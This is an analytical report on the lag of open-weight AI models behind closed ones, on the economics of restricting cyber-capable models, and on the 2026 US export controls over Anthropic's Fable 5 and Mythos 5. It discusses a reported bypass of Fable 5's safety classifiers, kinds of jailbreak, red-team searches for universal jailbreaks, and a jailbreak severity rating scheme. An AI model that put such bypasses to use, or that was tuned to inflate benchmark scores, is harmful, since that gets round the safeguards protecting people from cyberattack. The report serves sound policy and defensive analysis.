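yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this formula to the index published by Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Fable 5, had 60. GLM-5.2's lag would still be 3.4 months if Fable 5 had scored 90, because the formula measures the age of a level of ability and ignores how far the leader has moved on.

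Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated its index many times from randomly resampled scores, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have the higher central estimate.

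The stricter figure is probably closer to the truth. Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 index points, which is almost seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. A model that is 3.4 months behind at release will be 5.4 months behind two months later if no better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI's daily average includes these waiting periods, which a lag measured at release leaves out. The choice of tests also matters, because old models get similarly low scores on a modern benchmark. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, instead used tests that defined each era, and ran older open models on the software and hardware in use when they came out.

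### Estimates from three to nine months

Other estimates come from different tests and dates:

- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete.
- 4o4 AI summarises a study that applied the same idea to hacking tasks, with help from ten security professionals in estimating how long the tasks take.
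- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October comparison on the Cyber-ECI.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between a closed model's score and the first open-weight model to reach it.
- Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a forecast for Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models.

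| Source and month in 2026 | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability, best models on each day | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July | 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| 4o4 AI, date not given | Length of hacking tasks, GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks, fitted trends | 4.4 months |
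| Epoch AI, October | Cyber-ECI, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November | Forecast for Chinese models | Up to 9 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Most of the cyber estimates are longer than the general ones. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was closer to the leading closed models in general capability than in hacking. In July it came within 3 points of Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But two government institutes, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it significantly below the newest closed models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder reports that it could not reach the hardest levels of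 ExploitBench, although it did beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI had rated as probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released a month earlier. For a restriction imposed over hacking, six or seven months is therefore a better estimate of the gap than four.

AISI's two figures differ for a related reason. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 (released in February) on short tasks, but only Opus 4.5 (released the previous November) on a long simulated attack. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it comes from only a few ranges.

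Tom's Hardware gives two reasons for the November forecast that Chinese developers might slip from three to six months behind to nine months behind. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing capacity to Chinese companies, and American developers had improved their defences against distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Reuters had reported that Z.ai was delaying releases because it lacked chips. In the same article, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 47 points on Artificial Analysis's index and the leader, Fable 5.2, has 65.

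A few weeks later, Raschka put the same Kimi model only 93 days behind. Both results can be right, since one measures how far Kimi was from the leader and the other how long ago a model first reached Kimi's level. He may also have used different tests. If he counted back from the date of his post, Amazon's Ergo had reached a level that a closed model first reached on 9 June, the day Fable 5 went on sale.

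### Tuning to the test

Developers can shorten a model's measured lag by tuning it for public benchmarks, without making it much better at real work. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. At the index's recent pace, tuning that added 3 points to a model's score would cut its measured lag by about two and a half months.

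Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, describes one way this can happen in his newsletter, Interconnects. Leading American laboratories pay huge sums for new training environments, which are practice tasks for a model. Trailing laboratories buy the same environments later at a steep discount, and some may closely resemble the tests in a public index. Training on them can improve a model's real skill as well as its score. In an earlier issue, Lambert warned that an average over many tests can hide one result that differs dramatically from the rest.

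Epoch AI says its estimate may also be too short because it can only include models with enough public test results, and closed laboratories do not always release their best ones. The lag is therefore measured from a model's public release, which may be months after the developer first had it.

How long an attacker must wait also depends on the hardware they have. Mozilla's comparison uses models that run on a provider's machines. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 below. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for running Kimi K3. A criminal group can rent that hardware, but it would then depend on a provider.

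### Whether the lag will shrink

Past lags do not show when an open-weight model will match a particular restricted one. AISI says so about its own result: GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Counting back six to seven months from Epoch AI's October finding gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, so GLM-5.3 could be just short of Mythos Preview or about level with it. (If the count should start at GLM-5.3's release, it is probably short.)

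Extrapolating the trend is risky. Mozilla estimates that the length of task doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed doubling, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). If both rates continued, the open models would close that gap in

0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

That would mean parity in the summer of 2027. An earlier prediction of this kind failed. In *Prediction*, Dborin named 3 December 2026 as the day a frontier open-source model would appear, but on that day Raschka found the best open-weight model three months behind. Mozilla itself says the gap "resets every release cycle".

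Releasing a model can help competitors catch up sooner through distillation. In September, US agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data extracted from Fable 5, a claim that Mozilla described as "asserted, and unshown". If the claim is true, Anthropic's release of Fable 5 helped a substitute arrive sooner. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other work. Fable 5's classifiers may have kept most hacking out of its answers, leaving little for Moonshot to copy. In that case, the safeguards delayed a substitute for Fable 5's cyber ability, even though the release sped up the arrival of a substitute for its other abilities.

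### Whom a restriction delays

A six-month lag delays different groups by different amounts. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal or distil the restricted model, buy access to it through an intermediary, or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers have few such routes and mostly use what is easy to get. Scattered defenders, such as small companies and volunteer maintainers, often lack these routes too.

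The model assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of obtaining an adequate substitute. If a group's rate is λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the share still without a substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model supplies exactly that share, so

capability added by release = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the group.

Commey's illustrative rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. At those rates, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have found one after a year of restriction. An immediate release would therefore have equipped the 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders who would still be without one. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release helps defenders more. The result reverses at rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, when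 release would equip 82% of adversaries and 22% of defenders who would otherwise have no substitute.

Opportunistic attackers have a substitution rate near zero, so they gain almost the model's full capability from a release. A restriction that does little against a state can therefore still be worthwhile, because it keeps the model from thousands of less capable people.

Commey's model adds up benefits minus expected harm over time, gives later years less weight, and subtracts a one-time loss for anything irreversible. Commey uses it to compare four policies: controlled access, access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with removable safeguards, and open weights with almost none. In the linear version, faster substitution by adversaries always strengthens the case for release. There may be a single rate above which release is better than control, but if opportunistic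 misuse is severe enough, control is better at every rate.

With Commey's baseline numbers, a defender-first period narrowly beats safeguarded open weights, and both do much better than permanent control. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, safeguarded open weights did best in 43.6%, the defender-first period in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. With narrower or wider input ranges, the share for controlled access varies between 7.7% and 32.3%. Commey also lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long either side takes to find a substitute.

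The model also doesn't fit the third clock, because it treats each group's search as independent. When somebody publishes a strong open-weight model, everyone who can run it gets it on the same day. The independence assumption fits theft and private deals better. Anthropic's policy also doesn't exactly match any of the four options, because it followed the defender-first period with a hosted model rather than published weights.

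### How much a nine-week head start achieves

Commey also works out the chance that a defender given early access finishes deploying protection before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, adversaries substitute at rate λ and the window lasts τ years,

P(head start) = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Anthropic's nine weeks are 0.173 years. The first row of the table uses Commey's baseline rates, and the other two change one rate each.

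| Average time to deploy protection | Average time to find a substitute | Chance of a head start in nine weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 33% |
| 4.8 months | 4 months | 28% |
| 2.4 months | 12.6 months | 54% |

In a window this short, it hardly matters whether adversaries need four months or a year, and halving the time defenders take matters far more. Over a long window, the adversaries' speed becomes decisive. If they find substitutes in three months on average and defenders need two years, restriction succeeds only one time in nine, even with an unlimited window.

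### An example with invented numbers

The value of a delay depends on how many attackers it holds back, how long it lasts, what defenders repair in the meantime, and what defenders without access lose. The numbers here are invented to show how these factors combine.

Suppose 100 criminal groups want the model, and 40 of them already have a good substitute. The restriction delays the other 60, each of which would have done an extra $1 million of damage a month. Selected defenders need two months to get started and then repair 50 flaws a month, each of which saves $1 million in later damage. Outside the programme are 2,000 organisations that would each have avoided $40,000 of damage a month if they had had the model. For a delay of L months, the net benefit in millions of dollars is

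60 × L + 50 × (L − 2) − 80 × L

with the middle term set to zero for the first two months.

| Months gained | Attacks avoided | Saved by repairs | Lost by excluded defenders | Net benefit ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (GPT-5.5 is a full substitute) | 30 | 0 | 40 | −10 |
| 2 (attackers easily bypass Fable 5's safeguards) | 120 | 0 | 160 | −40 |
| 4 (an open-weight model, on the shorter estimates) | 240 | 100 | 320 | +20 |
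| 7 (an open-weight model, on AISI's ranges) | 420 | 250 | 560 | +110 |

The restriction breaks even if the capability gap lasts three and a third months. It would lose a little money if the gap lasted 93 days, Raschka's figure, but its gains would clearly exceed its cost if the gap lasted seven months, AISI's figure.

The length of the lag determines whether restriction is worthwhile only if restriction delays between 31 and 80 groups of attackers. If it delayed more than 80, it would be worthwhile however short the lag, because the attacks avoided would always exceed the excluded defenders' losses. If it delayed 30 or fewer, it would never be worthwhile. Delaying 50 groups instead of 60 raises the break-even lag from three and a third months to five. People who disagree about restriction may therefore agree on the lag but disagree about how many attackers have a substitute.

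The start-up time for repairs has a similar effect. With three months instead of two, the break-even point is again five months.

Restriction can gain more if excluded defenders get a safeguarded model before attackers get the capability. Suppose attackers still wait four months, but the safeguarded model reaches defenders after two and is half as useful to them as the restricted one. Their losses fall from $320 million to $240 million, and the net benefit of restriction rises from $20 million to $100 million. This works only if the safeguards stop the attackers.

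### Two readings of a short lag

A four-month lag could mean that restriction is futile, because attackers will have the capability by autumn anyway and defenders without access fall behind until then. The model attackers use instead may also be cheaper. AISI estimates that a full run on its cyber ranges costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, though DeepSeek's model gets much less far. Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate model. Withholding another one takes nothing from that state and may weaken the defenders, so only the harm avoided from other attackers could justify it.

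AISI interprets the lag in the opposite way, as preparation time that defenders should use because the same ability will be available without safeguards within months. In the invented example, there are no repairs in the first two months and 50 in each month after that, so a developer who ended the restriction after two months would have gone through the start-up period without gaining any repairs.

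The right reading depends mostly on whether defenders can deploy repairs faster than the gap closes. The evidence so far is not very encouraging. Garrity counted 202 fixes, or about 40 a month, though Anthropic's ledger may be incomplete.

A fix also protects people only once they install it. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla publishes its code, so anyone who reads a fix may be able to identify the flaw it corrects. Attackers with an open-weight model can then exploit the flaw before users update, even if no open-weight model can find it unaided. For open-source software, a head start in finding flaws could therefore increase the danger for a while unless maintainers also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering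 it.

Commey recommends tying a defender-first period to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date. A new foreign open-weight model, a large fall in running costs or a failure to deploy the promised repairs would each trigger a review. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to show in June how much of the at-risk software Glasswing's partners had repaired.

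## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later a US government order led the company to take it offline. Anthropic contested the order by comparing Fable 5 with weaker models already available to the public. In April, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of its exceptional hacking ability, and critics had responded by making the same kind of comparison.

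### From release to return

Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Its main requirement, quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic apply for a licence before sending Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to "any destination worldwide" or giving any foreign person access, wherever that person was. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

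According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The order was the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

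*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, cites a person close to the company as saying that government officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Amazon researchers later reported a way to bypass one of the model's safeguards.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on general sale the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated with the government over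 access for the other partners in Project Glasswing.

### The comparison with weaker models

In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models that were already public. If those models succeeded, the bypass had not given attackers any new capability.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The models it named were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8.

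This comparison is more relevant than most that developers publish about restricted models, because it uses the disputed output rather than a benchmark and includes other companies' models, one of them open-weight. In terms of the marginal risk formula, Anthropic was claiming that q (the chance of success with the new model) was no higher than b (the chance without it) on these tasks.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, though, and outsiders had little means of checking it. *Redeploying Fable 5* does not include the prompts, the transcripts or the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether a model that "could identify" a flaw found it every time or only once in many tries. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it pointed the weaker models to the faulty code, as AISLE had done in its April test, or made them search for it.

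A bigger problem is that the tasks were too easy to show what Fable 5 might do without its safeguards. A task that even Haiku 4.5 can complete is saturated, so it can't distinguish Fable 5 from much weaker models. Anthropic's results are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were harmless, but they don't show whether the same bypass would have worked for more dangerous tasks.

A better test would apply the bypass to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 usually can't. On CyScenarioBench, for example, Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of the simulated attacks and Opus 4.8 finished 16.6%. If Fable 5 with the bypass scored about 17%, the bypass would add little to what the public already had. If it scored about 37%, anyone who knew the technique would have most of the restricted model's ability. Anthropic does not appear to have published such a test.

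### Why a bypass can be harmless

Anthropic's answer to this problem depends on how it sets its classifiers. They are meant to block harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that might come from an attacker or a defender. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, a band Anthropic calls the safety margin. Widening the margin makes the classifiers less likely to miss a harmful request, but it also makes them block more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

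A user can therefore get past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes three cases:

- A minor jailbreak only unlocks requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole range of them.

Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor, including Amazon's.

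One harmless example is weak evidence about the bypasses that nobody has reported. Suppose that a share u of all working bypasses would unlock abilities that public models lack, and that people discover bypasses at random. The chance that the first n are all harmless is then

P(all harmless) = (1 − u)^n

Even if half of all bypasses were dangerous, there would be a 50% chance that the first one was harmless. Thirty harmless bypasses in a row would be much more reassuring, because that would happen only about 4% of the time if one bypass in ten were dangerous. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026) that all the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced benign or minor results, but it didn't say how many there were. Reported bypasses are also not a random sample, because someone who finds a dangerous one may use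 or sell it instead.

Attempts to break the safeguards are better evidence than the comparison with weaker models. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying and found no universal jailbreak. After Fable 5 returned, the research group FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against a selection of models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* and found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 either.

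Anthropic also argued more broadly that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreak, so recalling models for that reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is right if the government recalls every frontier model with such a jailbreak, but a narrower rule could apply only when the model behind the safeguards is much more dangerous than any public model. Under the narrower rule, a jailbreak of GPT-5.4 would not matter much, because GPT-5.4 has no exceptional ability for its safeguards to restrict. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could expose exceptional ability, since it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.

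### The government's reasons

Officials gave a broader reason than one jailbreak. In the letter of 12 June, Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He cited a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. He later described the concern as "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone the rules are meant to exclude.

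The worry about diversion, unlike the jailbreak, explains why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5's users already had a version with some of the safeguards lifted, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards made no difference to them. The worry also explains why Mythos 5 came back first, despite its looser safeguards. The Commerce Department could approve its users by name, as it did in the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Nobody could draw up such a list for a model on general sale, so Fable 5's return had to depend on its safeguards.

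Anthropic's comparison therefore addressed only part of the government's concern. It covered what one bypass had produced, but not whether a foreign intelligence service might steal the model, use it through an approved partner or find a better bypass. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick never specified which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The regulation he cited concerns users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order applied to foreigners from every country.

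Members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler about the decision in July. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) reports that one member asked about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

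CAISI's view makes the order harder to understand. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick wrote his letter, though they may have reached that view only afterwards, and CAISI may have worried about something else. The administration also claimed that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's report, while Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

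The government does not appear to have published the evaluation that Kessler mentioned, Amazon's report, any measurement of what the bypass added to public models, or the standard that Anthropic had to meet to get the controls lifted. Axios reported in late June that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. Outsiders can examine Anthropic's limited comparison, but they have no official test to compare it with.

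There was still a reasonable case for a short suspension. OpenAI's rule of acting before the evidence is in, which justifies a restriction when p × H > c, would apply. Officials learned of a way past the safeguards within three days of the launch. Anthropic itself said the model behind those safeguards was better than any other at exploiting software. If the bypass had been serious, attackers could have kept whatever they obtained before Anthropic fixed it. Even with a small probability p of a serious bypass, the expected harm p × H might have exceeded the cost c of a few days offline.

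That argument gets weaker with time, because testing reduces the uncertainty while the harm from the controls grows. Anthropic had already confirmed on 12 June that GPT-5.5 showed the level of capability described in the report it had seen. A government laboratory with access to the models should have been able to repeat such a check within days and then try the bypass on harder tasks. The controls lasted 18 days, during which defenders also lost access to the model, a harm Katie Moussouris of Luta Security had stressed when she criticized the order.

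### Whether access counts as an export

The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to limit exports of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Those goods physically leave the country, but when a foreign user sends Fable 5 a prompt and gets an answer, the model's parameters stay on the developer's computers.

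According to Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department might defend treating this as an export by arguing that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to handing over the technology. But export rules on transfers to foreigners inside the United States cover only source code, the version of a program that people write and read. They exclude the compiled version that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

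### Why the controls ended

The withdrawal does not show that officials had accepted Anthropic's comparison. By the end of June, Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, computing power for testing, and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick's explanation, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests that he thought the risks had changed, not that they had been negligible from the start.

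If Anthropic's comparison was right, however, the new classifier hardly reduced the risk on these tasks. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests from ordinary programmers. The change was useful mainly if the bypass could have unlocked more than Amazon's report showed, which Anthropic denied.

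### April's claims and June's

In April, Anthropic wrote that AI models could surpass almost all humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it withheld Mythos Preview from the public for that reason. In June, it said that the capability described in the report that prompted the government's order was "widely available from other models". Someone who read only these two statements might conclude that Anthropic exaggerated the danger in April or played it down in June.

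The two statements can both be true because they concern different things. The April statement was about what a model could do for users whom Anthropic did not block, while the June statement was about what Amazon's researchers had obtained from a safeguarded model on one set of tasks. Anthropic repeated both claims in *Redeploying Fable 5*, where it wrote that Mythos 5 had "prodigious" cybersecurity capabilities and that Fable 5 provided "no such unique offensive capabilities".

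But both models have the same parameters, so the claim about Fable 5 is a claim about its safeguards. Anthropic expects somebody will eventually find universal jailbreaks. Anyone who had one for Fable 5 could get much of what Mythos 5 offers, at least until Anthropic's monitoring detected them. The company also claimed more than its comparison supported when it said its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on sale. The thousands of hours of testing give that claim some support, but the comparison of one report's tasks adds very little.

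Some commentators made the opposite mistake. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the bypass was minor, while admitting to "very limited knowledge" of it, and concluded that fears of a fundamentally more capable AI seemed unjustified for now. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a trivial result from the safeguarded version is almost no evidence about the version without safeguards. The exploit tests are much better evidence about that version.

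Each claim suited Anthropic at the time. The claim of exceptional ability justified a restriction that also advertised the model, while the claim of ordinary ability was a reason to let the company resume sales. Both can still be true, but they would have been easier to believe if someone else had run the June comparison.

### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been so hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began to draft one, based on four criteria:

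- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

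In early July, Anthropic turned these criteria into a draft scale with five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers add up the scores on the four criteria to get the level. They may then raise the level, for instance if the jailbreak has exposed a severe flaw in widely used software, but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

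The capability gain corresponds to q − b in the formula for marginal risk, N × f × (q − b) × D. Discoverability and ease of weaponization affect how many attackers can use the jailbreak, which corresponds roughly to N × f. There is no separate criterion for the damage D, although capability gain gets a top score only if misuse of the output would have severe consequences.

It may seem odd to add the scores when the formula multiplies its terms. On a scale where each level is several times as serious as the last, though, adding is the right operation, because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

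log(marginal risk) = log N + log f + log(q − b) + log D

This also explains why the scoring has to stop when the capability gain is zero. If q equals b, the marginal risk is zero however many attackers know the technique. In the logarithmic version, log(q − b) falls towards minus infinity as the gain shrinks, and no score on the other criteria can make up for that. Without this rule, a well-known but useless jailbreak could get a high rating only because it is easy to find and use.

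Anthropic illustrates the point with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it just before then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would get level 0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Anthropic applies the same idea to what it lets Fable 5 do. It aims to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and treats finding easier flaws as low-risk. Anthropic therefore has to track what its rivals' models can find and update its restrictions whenever those models improve.

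### Weaknesses of a moving baseline

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would have a capability gain of zero and so be rated level 0, regardless of the other three criteria. The rating would depend entirely on the comparison with public models, so whoever chose the tasks and ran the weaker models would in effect decide the outcome. The draft also leaves reviewers to work out whether a finding that produced only easy results could produce harder ones, and a company that wants its model back on sale has little reason to investigate that thoroughly.

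A second difficulty is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose that attackers succeed 10% of the time with existing tools, and that jailbreaking each of the next ten models adds 5 percentage points. If each model becomes part of the baseline for the next, no single jailbreak looks very serious, but attackers end up succeeding 60% of the time. Marginal risk is the right measure for a decision about one model, but a poor way to track the total risk across releases.

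One developer's poor safeguards can also lower the ratings of jailbreaks of other developers' models. If a strong public model barely resists misuse, nearly all of its ability counts as available, and a jailbreak of a better-protected model with similar ability adds nothing. Open-weight models will have this effect even if every company that hosts a model is careful. If they lag by six or seven months, as the cyber estimates suggest, a jailbreak that gave attackers Mythos-level exploits in June 2026 might add little capability by early 2027.

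### The November version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's July draft but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum asked for comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then. Developers and governments therefore still had no agreed standard in use at the start of December.

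The new version scores each criterion from 0 to 3:

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Experts must steer the model throughout | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
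| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum treats capability gain as the most important of the four, and it limits how far the other scores can move the final rating. A score of 0 means that the developer should handle the jailbreak through its usual policies and security ratings, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

The definition of the top score for capability gain is a useful change. It places a jailbreak between two reference points, the tools that attackers already have and the same model with no safeguards at all. If qⱼ is an attacker's chance of success with the jailbroken model, the score roughly measures

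(qⱼ − b) / (q − b)

where q is the chance with the unsafeguarded model. Anthropic's June comparison gave an estimate of qⱼ − b for a few easy tasks on which q − b was also about zero, since any competent model could do them. The fraction is then zero divided by zero, which has no value. To score Amazon's bypass properly, testers would have needed tasks on which Mythos 5 clearly beat the public models.

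## Who sets the threshold and who can check it

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order gave the government its own test of hacking ability for deciding which AI models need its attention. The test's tasks and threshold score are classified.

### A benchmark as a trigger

The order's text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to build the test: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models". The same bodies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

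- ask the government whether a model under development is covered,
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it,
- work with the government to choose those partners.

An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The law firm adds that the public usually gets a model only after the partners do, so the delay can exceed 30 days. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves.

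A high score therefore involves the government, but it doesn't by itself keep a model from the public. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that because the process is voluntary, major developers may decline to take part, and the government could then miss a dangerous model however good its test is. The criteria may also be too narrow, or the review too short to find the risks.

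The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order contains no penalties, but that a company that declines to take part may find it harder to win government contracts or to be chosen as a trusted partner for other companies' models.

### Whether the framework is a licence

The Trump administration finished its AI framework in time for its August deadline, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI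 framework*. Large companies had read the rules by then but open-source developers had largely missed the preview, so Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favoured established firms. The framework was still unpublished on 6 October, according to Gold (2026) in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

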